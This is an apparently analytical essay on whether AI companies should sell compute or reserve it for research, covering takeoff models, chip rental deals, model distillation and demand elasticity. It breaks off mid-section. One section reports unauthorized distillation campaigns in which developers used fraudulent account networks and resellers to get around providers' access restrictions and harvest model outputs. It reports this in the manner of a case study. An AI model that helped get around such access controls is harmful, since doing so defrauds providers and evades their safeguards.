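Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that AI companies have to worry about opportunity cost more than marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. In his example, someone who has already spent $1,000 on a factory keeps making widgets as long as each sells for more than the $10 it costs to make. Almost any paid use of an AI chip brings in more than its marginal cost, so marginal cost doesn't help the owner choose between uses.

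Microsoft gave chips to its own applications and researchers before Azure customers. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft's own workloads have higher gross margins and bring in more over a customer's lifetime. That is a good reason to put applications ahead of Azure, but it doesn't explain why research also came ahead of Azure, because research has no customers or margin. To compare research with sales, a company has to measure both in the same unit. One option is to measure sales by how much research compute the revenue could buy later.

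### The rule

Suppose a company has one chip for a year and pays the rent on it either way. If it uses the chip for research, it gets one chip-year of research now. If it serves customers, it earns r dollars. When a later chip-year costs c dollars, that money buys r/c of them. Selling wins when

r/c > value of a chip-year of research now ÷ value of a chip-year of research when the new chips arrive

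The left side is how many later chip-years the company can buy, and the right side is how many it needs to break even. "Value" here means how much closer the research brings the company to a goal such as fully automated AI research.

If the cost of chips stays the same, r/c is 1 ÷ (1 − gross margin). OpenAI averaged about $28,000 of revenue and $17,000 of cost per H100e in 2025, which gives 1.6. OpenBrain's 75% margin in 2026 gives 4, and Anthropic's 85% margin in the first half of 2026 gives 6.7.

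### Is early research worth more than late research?

The right side of the rule is harder to estimate because two effects work against each other. AI researchers improve during a takeoff, so a chip-year achieves more later, which favours selling now. But early progress speeds up later progress, which favours reserving.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers a way to compare them. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an 18-month takeoff in which

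Pace of progress = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε

F is the capability of the company's best model, and φ(F) is how productive that model is at research. Gan assumes that this productivity rises tenfold during the takeoff and again makes the square-root assumption, setting ε to 1/2. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), uses the same exponent.

In this model the two forces cancel exactly. The takeoff is like a list of steps, where the first needs 10 units of research effort and the last needs only 1, because a much better model does the work by then. The total effort needed is fixed, so each unit reduces what remains by the same amount whether the company spends it in January or in June. A unit spent in January completes a smaller part of the list at first, but it brings forward the date when the better model takes over the work.

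The remaining factor is diminishing returns. If effort grows with the square root of research compute, an extra chip adds less when the company already has many. If research compute grows fourfold in a year, an extra chip-year at the end adds half as much effort as one at the start, so the company needs two later chip-years to replace one now. In general, this break-even number is the growth in research compute raised to the power 1 − ε. It is 2.8 for chips that arrive after 18 months, when research compute has grown eightfold.

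This depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.3, the company would need 4.3 later chip-years after 18 months, while with 0.85 it would need only 1.4. People who think compute is the main bottleneck in research should therefore be more willing to sell when the goal is far away, because a large stock of later chips loses less of its value to diminishing returns.

The two forces don't always cancel. If a company will soon have a better model regardless of its next few months of research, perhaps because a large training run is nearly finished, compute will be more productive later, which favours selling now. If being ahead is valuable in itself, for instance because it attracts customers or deters rivals, early research is worth more than Gan's model implies.

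A lead may also not last as long as its owner hopes. Whitfill points out that if OpenAI used GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a rival could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps. This only works if the rival can access GPT-8 and use it to train another model.

### A distant goal

A hypothetical company in 2026 has OpenBrain's prices, with $40,000 of revenue and $10,000 of cost per chip-year, and its research goal is at least two and a half years away. If it uses 1,000 H100e to serve customers for a year, it earns $40 million, which buys 4,000 chip-years that arrive after 18 months. Its research compute has grown eightfold by then, so those 4,000 chip-years are worth as much as 1,410 today, or 41% more than the 1,000 it could have reserved for research.

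At OpenAI's average ratio for 2025, the same sale would buy only 1,650 later chip-years, worth about 580 chip-years today, and reserving would be better even with a distant goal. At Anthropic's ratio of 6.7, selling would be more than twice as good as reserving.

OpenBrain is a harder case because it moves so much compute to experiments in 2027. It uses about 22 times as many chips for experiments in the last quarter of 2027 as it does on average in 2026. By the square-root rule, one extra chip for experiments in 2026 is worth 4.7 extra chips in late 2027, but selling that chip's output would buy only 4. OpenBrain might have done better to start shifting compute to experiments earlier.

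### A twelve-month takeoff

In 2027 OpenBrain earns $78,000 per chip-year. If a chip-year still costs $10,000, each one it sells pays for 7.8 later ones, nearly twice as many as the year before. But if the takeoff lasts only twelve months, chips ordered at the start arrive after it ends, so they are worth nothing for that research, however much customers pay.

The better choice changes somewhere between these two cases. The table gives the lowest r/c at which selling beats reserving, assuming that the company's compute grows fourfold a year, that research speed scales with the square root of compute, and that the company pays for a full year of the new chips even if the takeoff ends sooner.

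| Time until the research goal | Chips arrive after 12 months | Chips arrive after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Never | Never |
| 15 months | 6.3 | Never |
| 18 months | 3.4 | Never |
| 24 months | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 30 months or more | 2.0 | 2.8 |

With a ratio of 7.8 and chips that take 12 months to arrive, OpenBrain should sell if the takeoff will last longer than about 14 months. If chips take 18 months, the threshold rises to 21 months. With a ratio of 4, the two thresholds are 17 and 26 months.

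AI 2027 is close to the first of these thresholds. In the race ending, Agent-5 is in use by November 2027, ten months after Agent-2, so OpenBrain is right to reserve. In the slower ending, superintelligence arrives after about 15 months, and selling could be slightly better if the chips came as early as possible. A company that doesn't know which ending it is in would probably want to reserve more as the evidence for a short takeoff grows.

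### How economic models divide compute

Economists and forecasters have built several models of how compute is divided during a takeoff, but none of those below derives chip supply from an AI company's sales.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models how the whole world's compute is divided among uses. Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of the economy's cognitive tasks. The share of compute used for the largest training run then grows about threefold a year until it reaches a cap. The share that runs AI systems doing software research rises quickly to about 20%. What remains goes to AI systems doing hardware research and those serving customers in the rest of the economy.

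Davidson mentions in a note that the extra investment could come from AI revenue or from outsiders impressed by demonstrations, but estimates an overall growth rate rather than modeling either source in detail. A company therefore can't use the model to tell whether selling more would bring it more chips.

The model is still useful for judging how often new chips would arrive in time. In Davidson's simulations, AI takes a median of 4.3 years to go from automating 20% of the tasks in software and hardware research to automating all of them. In a tenth of the simulations, it takes less than 1.6 years. So chips ordered at the 20% point, with an 18-month wait, would arrive before full automation about nine times out of ten. But Davidson starts counting much earlier than AI 2027 does, so a good part of those 4.3 years may have passed by the time a company has an automated coder.

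Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has an imaginary planner divide the world's compute between training and inference to maximize people's consumption over time. More training lets AI do more kinds of work, and more inference lets it do a larger amount. Research into better software and chips requires money rather than compute, so experiments and AI researchers never compete with customers for chips. The planner also has no rivals.

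Epoch AI's earlier *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes that companies should spend similar amounts on the two. That rule concerns whether to train a better model or let a weaker one work longer on each request, not whether to sell agents or reserve compute for research. OpenAI's even split in 2025 looks similar, but the half that didn't go to inference covered all research compute, not just training.

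Gan's model is the closest to the choice a company faces. It starts with 50% of compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Halving the capabilities share delays the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

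Gan mainly asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends partly on whether customers can use the chips that the company no longer needs for capability research after the takeoff. If they can use all of them, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot if the takeoff ends later. Reserving chips for research can then benefit the customers who go without them in the meantime. If the freed chips don't suit customers' work, customers lose much less from a delay.

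Gan treats the company's stock of chips as fixed because companies order most of their compute well before they use it. This assumption is reasonable over 18 months, but it leaves out the main financial reason to sell. The decision rule above has the opposite weakness, since it assumes that every dollar of sales can become compute.

### Where the rule breaks down

A company can't always buy more chips, however much it has earned. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. A 30% rise between the sale and the purchase would reduce the ratio from 4 to 3.1, which is still enough to justify selling when the goal is distant. If prices doubled, the ratio would fall to 2, and the company should reserve its compute.

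Prices could rise much further if everyone tried to expand at once. GATE's formula for the cost of new compute includes bottlenecks such as chip factories, which take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. Epoch AI thinks total cost rises more than quadratically with the rate of expansion. If it rose roughly with the cube of that rate, for example, doubling the world's stock of chips within a year could make the last chip four times as expensive as when nobody was expanding. The largest companies can avoid this for a while by taking chips from others. But if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% of the total within five years.

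Renting chips that are already running poses the opposite problem for the rule, because a company that can rent as many as it wants within a month hardly has to choose between selling and reserving. It can rent chips for its customers, keep its existing ones for research, and profit as long as customers pay more than the rent. At $78,000 of revenue per chip-year, OpenBrain could afford rents several times what it pays under long contracts. The company has to choose again when chip owners refuse to rent or when rents rise to what customers pay.

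The revenue figures are also averages, but a company deciding whether to move one more chip needs to know what its least valuable customers pay. Under Gan's square-root assumption about how customers value compute, the last chip is worth half the average. If revenue follows the same pattern, OpenBrain's ratio for 2026 drops from 4 to 2 and Anthropic's from 6.7 to 3.3. With an 18-month wait and a distant goal, OpenBrain should then reserve its last chip, while Anthropic should still sell.

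For the same reason, a company should rarely put all its chips to one use. If revenue grows with the square root of the number of chips serving customers, a company that moves half of those chips to research loses only 29% of its revenue. As it moves more, each chip still serving customers earns more, and each chip added to research contributes less than the one before. The company should stop moving chips when the next one would be worth the same in either use. Dean's projection that OpenBrain keeps 13% of its compute for customers is at least the right kind of answer, because it splits compute between the two uses.

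OpenAI could cut back service to its free users first. Anthropic may have less to gain from cutting back, because the customers it turns away at peak hours might pay nearly as much as those it serves.

Contracts also interfere with the rule. For a company that has ordered chips as far ahead as Anthropic, selling AI agents in early 2027 mainly helps pay for chips it has already ordered. If the company is short of cash, it has to sell agents to keep those chips, even when the research would be worth more.

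Finally, if investors will pay for every chip a company can get, an extra dollar of sales saves the owners a dollar but doesn't buy more compute, so reserving looks better than it does under the rule. But investors also look at sales, and Anthropic's share sale raised about $1.20 for each dollar of its yearly revenue. Nobody knows how much of that money a small cut in sales would have cost, so adding the full $1.20 to r would be a mistake.

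### SpaceX rents out the chips themselves

A developer can also sell compute without selling a model. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and weeks later about 110,000 to Google for $920 million a month (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*). The two contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion.

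Anthropic pays about $46,000 per chip a year and Google pays about $100,000, but the chips may differ in computing power. Anthropic's include all of Colossus 1, which holds about 220,000 chips, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. If Anthropic's other chips are all GB200s, it pays about $27,000 a year per H100 equivalent, roughly 1.6 times OpenAI's average cost in 2025. Google would pay about $40,000 per H100 equivalent if it gets only GB200s.

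SpaceX gave up little research by renting out Colossus 1 to Anthropic. It built the site to train Grok, but Grok had not filled it, as Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX was also moving its own training to the newer Colossus 2. One estimate put Grok's revenue at less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was heading for more than $40 billion and lacked compute. SpaceX's prospectus described the deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. When a chip would otherwise sit idle, the right side of the rule is close to zero, so almost any rent is worth taking.

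Renting out those chips could make sense for SpaceX even if it had research to run on them. GATE estimates that an H100 costs about $30,000 and loses about 30% of its value a year, or $9,000 in the first year. A rent of $27,000 is three times that loss, not counting buildings, power and staff. If those doubled the total cost, r/c would still be 1.5.

SpaceX can also replace chips unusually fast. In 2024 its AI business got the first Colossus cluster running in 122 days by converting an existing factory. With a four-month wait and compute growing fourfold a year, the break-even ratio is only about 1.3. Matching that speed again would require a suitable building and a supplier with chips to deliver.

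SpaceX must give 90 days' notice to take its chips back, which could use up a quarter of a twelve-month takeoff. Customers can leave on the same terms. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that they might leave if cheaper capacity appeared.

SpaceX's AI revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, as Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. The two rental contracts pay $6.5 billion a quarter at their full rates, so they could explain the whole increase, although SpaceX also bought the coding company Cursor.

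Even so, rent doesn't cover the cost of expansion. SpaceX's AI business spent $16.4 billion on capital in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Analysts expect SpaceX's total debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. SpaceX is therefore buying chips well before its customers have paid for them, and the rental business is valuable partly because it reassures the people funding the rest.

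When SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic, the biggest drawback may be that it helps a competitor. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to serve Claude subscribers, but that frees more of its other chips for research. The decision rule doesn't include this effect because it covers only a company's own progress. A company that cares about its position relative to rivals should charge them more than it would charge a bank or a hospital for the same chips.

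Other developers have also shown interest in leasing out compute. In April, Thompson wrote that Meta could serve consumers without an opportunity cost because it had no cloud or enterprise customers competing for its chips. By July, Meta was reportedly in talks to lease compute to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years. If Anthropic will pay that much, Meta gives up revenue when it uses those chips for its chatbot or for research.

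## Cheaper distilled models as a source of revenue

If a distilled model costs a tenth as much to run as its parent and does the work well enough, a company can serve the same customers with a tenth of the chips and use the rest for research. How much it gains depends on its prices. If competition forces it to cut prices tenfold as well, it earns the same revenue per chip as before, so it can't move chips to research without losing income.

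### How a company distils its own model

Developers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. The company usually starts with a small model already trained on ordinary text. It gives the teacher many prompts, such as coding problems, discards the poor answers and trains the student to reproduce the good ones.

A company that owns the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for the next token. After the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 95% and "Sydney" 4%. A student trained to match these numbers learns more from each token than one trained only on the teacher's output text.

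A weakness of this method, off-policy distillation, is that the student never practises on its own mistakes. If it makes an error in the third line of a proof, it has to continue from a position that may never occur in the teacher's proofs. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher provides the reward.

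The company then compares the student with the teacher on a range of tests and trains it further where it does badly, for instance with extra examples or with problems whose answers a program can check.

A small student model sometimes learns less from the strongest teacher than from a weaker one, because the strongest teacher's reasoning may be too long or complex for it to absorb. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two teachers with broadly similar benchmark scores, and the student learned more from the slightly lower-scoring one, whose reasoning was closer to its own. A company with a very large model may therefore get a better small model by first distilling the large one into a medium-sized model, then distilling that into the small one.

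### What the small model keeps and loses

Reasoning skill seems to survive distillation better than factual knowledge. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separated the two with 25 tables of random digits, which a model could know only by memorising them. The student models knew 20 of the tables and could look up entries in a chain, where each step uses the previous result. They couldn't solve branching problems, where a model works out separate parts and then combines them.

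Students distilled from a teacher that could solve branching problems solved 79% of such problems with a structure neither model had trained on, compared with less than 1% for a control group. When the teacher had instead learned the five missing tables, its students answered only 13% of simple questions about them. On real benchmarks, distillation raised mathematics scores by 6.5 percentage points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

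The cause was mainly the way the training measured error. Developers train the student to reduce the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If T is the teacher's probability for each possible token and S is the student's, there are two versions:

Forward KL = sum of T × log(T/S)

Reverse KL = sum of S × log(S/T)

Tang and Yang's main experiments used reverse KL, which weights each token by how likely the student is to produce it. Suppose the teacher gives the right name a 98% probability and the student gives it 0.1%. If both divide the remaining probability in the same proportions, reverse KL pushes the student towards the right name about 90 times more weakly than forward KL. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, the students learned many more of the missing facts.

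The teachers were the same size as the students, so the experiment doesn't measure what a company loses by making a model ten times smaller. A small model also has less room to store facts, so a commercial one may lose more than these students did. This matters less for an agent that can look things up in a customer's files than for a chatbot that answers from memory.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a distilled model can match its teacher's main test score but be less safe, give less varied answers or judge its own uncertainty less accurately. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the distilled model may also benefit less from later training.

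### Prices and capability gaps in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI sells one model at a tenth of the price of its best model, the same ratio as the mini models in AI 2027. The prices below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026).

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Price relative to Astra |
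|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | 1/5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 | 1/10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 1/100 |

Prices for small models can also fall quickly. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the GPT-5.6 version of Luna, quoted by Willison, listed prices of $1 for input and $6 for output. OpenAI cut both prices by 80% in July. The GPT-6 version that followed in September was cheaper still, with an input price a tenth of what it was in June.

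The table lists small models' prices, which may fall faster or slower than their costs. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July price cut to more efficient models, routing and software, and doesn't mention distillation. The table therefore doesn't show how much distillation alone saves.

OpenAI's comparisons suggest that its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, performed about as well as the leading models of a year earlier, at 6% of their cost per task. How far it trails the frontier varies by task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, Luna beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower. The mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra roughly matched the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*.

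If OpenBrain's mini model were a full year behind its full-size model, competitors' full-size models would be better than the mini model, since those competitors trail OpenBrain by less than a year. OpenBrain would then have to compete on price. AI 2027 assumes a much smaller gap, since Agent-3-mini is better than anything else on the market.

Many customers don't need the best model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models. In December 2025, the best model scored above 0.7 on an index of eight tests, but about 90% of the tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation.

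### What a tenfold cost reduction does

Suppose a company has one million H100e and uses half of them to serve customers with its large model and the other half for research. It then moves every customer to a distilled model that needs a tenth as much compute. If customers want the same amount of output, serving them takes only 50,000 H100e, and the other 450,000 can go to research. Research compute rises from 500,000 to 950,000 H100e, which speeds up research by 38% under the square-root assumption. Ending sales altogether would speed it up by 41%, so the company gets nearly the whole speedup and keeps its customers.

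But customers usually buy more when the price falls. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how much more: a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about e%. If price and cost both fall tenfold and e stays constant, the quantity sold is multiplied by 10^e. Each unit of output needs a tenth of the compute, so

Change in serving compute = 10^e ÷ 10 = 10^(e − 1)

Revenue changes by the same factor, because each unit also sells for a tenth of the old price.

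| Elasticity | Output sold | Serving compute and revenue | H100e needed for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 0.1 times | 50,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 158,000 |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged | 500,000 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 1.58 million |

The compute used for serving falls only if the elasticity of demand, e, is below 1. If e is 0.5, the company frees 342,000 H100e but loses 68% of its revenue. If e is 1.5, customers want more output than the company could produce with all its chips.

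The company can do better by keeping part of the saving as profit. If e is 1.5 and it cuts the price to about a third instead of a tenth, it sells five times as much output, using half as many chips as before and bringing in 71% more revenue. If e is 0.5, it has no reason to cut the price, and keeping the old price frees 450,000 H100e with no loss of revenue. Both cases assume that customers can't get a similar model more cheaply elsewhere.

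### How demand responds to price

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.11, which would put the market close to the dividing line of 1. They used daily data on open models, which several providers sell at different prices because anyone can download them. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

It also overstates how much the whole market would respond. A provider that cuts its price can take customers from other providers of the same model, and OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper providers. When every provider cuts its price, extra demand has to come from new uses. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market's elasticity is substantially smaller in the short run, which would mean that cheaper models free some chips.

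*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that demand was inelastic overall, though people used some very cheap, fast models for many more tasks. This is some evidence of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use raises total consumption. But if a model becomes ten times cheaper to run, customers have to use ten times as many tokens to keep the same chips busy.

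Over several years, demand is probably more elastic, because businesses need time to find new uses and redesign their work. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) documents a roughly 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026. Yet OpenAI spent more than four times as much on serving customers in 2025 as in 2024. Better models and new users explain part of that growth, so these figures don't measure elasticity. But cheaper output has not freed chips at OpenAI so far.

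Customers may also respond to lower prices by choosing a better model. The price of matching GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, but the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed about the same during 2025. A company that frees chips by serving a mini model may need them again once customers ask for the model's successor.

A one-year takeoff might end before most businesses had adjusted, so the lower short-run elasticity seems the better guide. OpenAI could help test this by publishing how much customers used Luna before and after the July price cut.

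### What the smaller model costs the company

Distillation takes little compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. Suppose a teacher with 10 trillion parameters, the size Dean assumes for early 2027, processes 10 trillion tokens to train a student a tenth its size. The teacher needs 2 × 10^26 operations and the student 0.6 × 10^26. The total is about 1% of OpenBrain's compute in the second quarter of 2027, or 27,500 H100e for a year. A company that frees 450,000 H100e would recover this compute in about three weeks. The estimate leaves out the student's first training on ordinary text and any failed attempts.

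Lost sales of the larger model could cost OpenAI more. A customer who spends $1 million on output from Astra could buy the same number of tokens from Terra for $100,000. But the switch would free most of the chips that had served this customer, so OpenAI would gain overall if those chips were valuable enough for research.

New models differ in how many sales they take from older ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 mostly added to total use. These comparisons cover only the 20 days before and after each release, and Grok was free in at least one popular coding app. None of them directly tests whether a small model takes sales from the larger model it was distilled from.

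The largest drawback may be pressure to match rivals' prices. Franzen notes that GPT-6 Sol costs exactly the same as Claude Sonnet 5. Luna competes with models such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which costs $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, according to Demirer and colleagues, although open models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025.

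In the economic model in *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics), the least demanding customers switch to cheap open models and the most demanding keep paying for the best. The AI company then does best by lowering prices for the customers in between. They are the most likely buyers of a mini model, so a high margin on it may not last.

### Distilled models as internal researchers

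The company can also use the small model for its own research. The 6% of compute that runs OpenBrain's 300,000 AI researchers in early 2027 could run about 3 million copies of a model that needs a tenth as much compute, but all of them would need experiments to work on.

OpenBrain would probably gain more by keeping 300,000 copies and using the freed chips for experiments. Replacing every copy with a mini model would raise the share of compute for experiments from 14% to 19.4%. Under the square-root assumption, research would go about 18% faster if the mini model were as good a researcher as its parent. But most of the acceleration in AI 2027 comes from more capable researchers, so a weaker model could easily slow research more than the extra experiments would speed it up.

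Using large and small models together avoids some of this loss. OpenAI suggests that customers use Sol to plan a coding project and the cheaper Luna to write and test well-specified parts. A company could likewise use its large model to choose and interpret experiments and small models to write the code.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain also uses distillation to improve its best model, through a method called iterated distillation and amplification. The company lets a model think for much longer or runs many copies on the same problem, then selects the best results. It trains a new model to reach those results with less compute, and repeats the process with the new model. The AI Futures Project says early versions of this method have worked for years on problems with clear answers, such as those in mathematics and coding.

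Internal research can reduce the cost of serving customers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in a human-led process, rewrote some of the low-level software that runs on its chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. If the company with one million H100e made the same saving across all its models and demand stayed the same, it would free 100,000 H100e, even without selling a smaller model.

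## What rivals learn from a model that is on sale

When a company sells a model, its rivals can train their own models on its answers, use it in their research, or take its release as proof that an idea works. By most measures, the best models that anyone could download in 2026 were three to seven months behind the best ones on sale. Nobody has measured how much larger that gap would have been if the leading companies had sold nothing. During a fast takeoff, rivals' use of the model for research probably harms the seller most, because they can use a purchased agent from the day it goes on sale, while training on its answers takes months.

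### Training on another company's answers

In unauthorised distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. It has only text to learn from, because AI companies don't normally give customers their models' full probabilities for each token. The most useful text is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which several companies now hide.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. Anthropic said it had used internet addresses and account data to trace the traffic, and that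 other companies had seen some of the same activity.

DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers. Moonshot and MiniMax focused on coding and tool use. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

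In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The table gives the approximate number of exchanges in each disclosure.

| Developer | February disclosure | September disclosure | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
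| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

The counts are a poor measure of growth because Anthropic may have become better at spotting this traffic. The seventh developer, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Some of the exchanges in the table were therefore used to serve customers as well as to collect training data.

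Other American companies have made similar complaints. According to Just Security, a journal of national security law, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. Google published a report on attempts to distil its models.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six developers, called distillation the core of those companies' strategy, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. Some details look unreliable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period.

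Chinese commentators reject the accusations. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, called them an attempt to "kick away the ladder", the state-run Global Times reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when the article appeared. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

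Some of the dispute is about the term "distillation attack". Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, considers the term dangerous because it confuses a standard training method with fraud. According to bayesiansapien's summary of *The Distillation Panic* (2026), he thinks this confusion is behind several bills in Congress and an executive order that could hurt American companies building on Chinese models.

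### How much the copied answers help

Lambert is also one of the better-informed sceptics about the benefits of distillation. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects after the February disclosure, he judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3 used a comparable dataset of only 20 billion tokens. But he did not think it was crucial to the Chinese models' abilities, partly because training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse.

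DeepSeek's use no longer looks negligible. If Lambert's assumption is right, the 12.1 million exchanges in July contained 120 to 300 billion tokens, about the same as the combined total for the other two companies, which he had called substantial. DeepSeek may not have kept all of this data.

In August, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that copied answers matter less than they used to. They are most useful early in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from ordinary text, when a developer shows it roughly a million problems with good answers. After that, the model improves largely through reinforcement learning, in which it has to make its own attempts, and a rival's answers can't replace those. Lambert was replying to Ben Thompson of Stratechery, who thinks distillation now happens during reinforcement learning too and is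 becoming more important.

Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it published no figures with that statement. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. Lambert builds the kind of open model that new restrictions might affect.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) bases an outside estimate on the case of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

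| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A developer without R1's outputs would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to match models trained on those outputs on GPQA, and orders of magnitude more to match them on MATH. Epoch AI suspects that results on a few tests exaggerate the benefit. It guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation has the same effect as multiplying a developer's compute several times. It doubts that this is enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

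That guess allows a rough estimate of how much of its lead the leader could lose. If everyone's compute grows fourfold a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 20 months behind in chips. If distillation makes the rival's chips three times as effective, it is in effect about 10 months behind, so the leader loses up to 10 months of its lead. Lambert, however, doubts that the effect would be easy to see in the time rivals take to catch up. The true loss could be anywhere between 10 months and an amount too small to see easily.

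Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that stopping the copying would only temporarily set back the developers that rely on it, and that independent developers would suffer most. Large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

### How far behind the followers are

The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, shows how long a lead lasts while the leaders are selling. Many of the best open-weight models come from the Chinese developers in the table of campaigns above.

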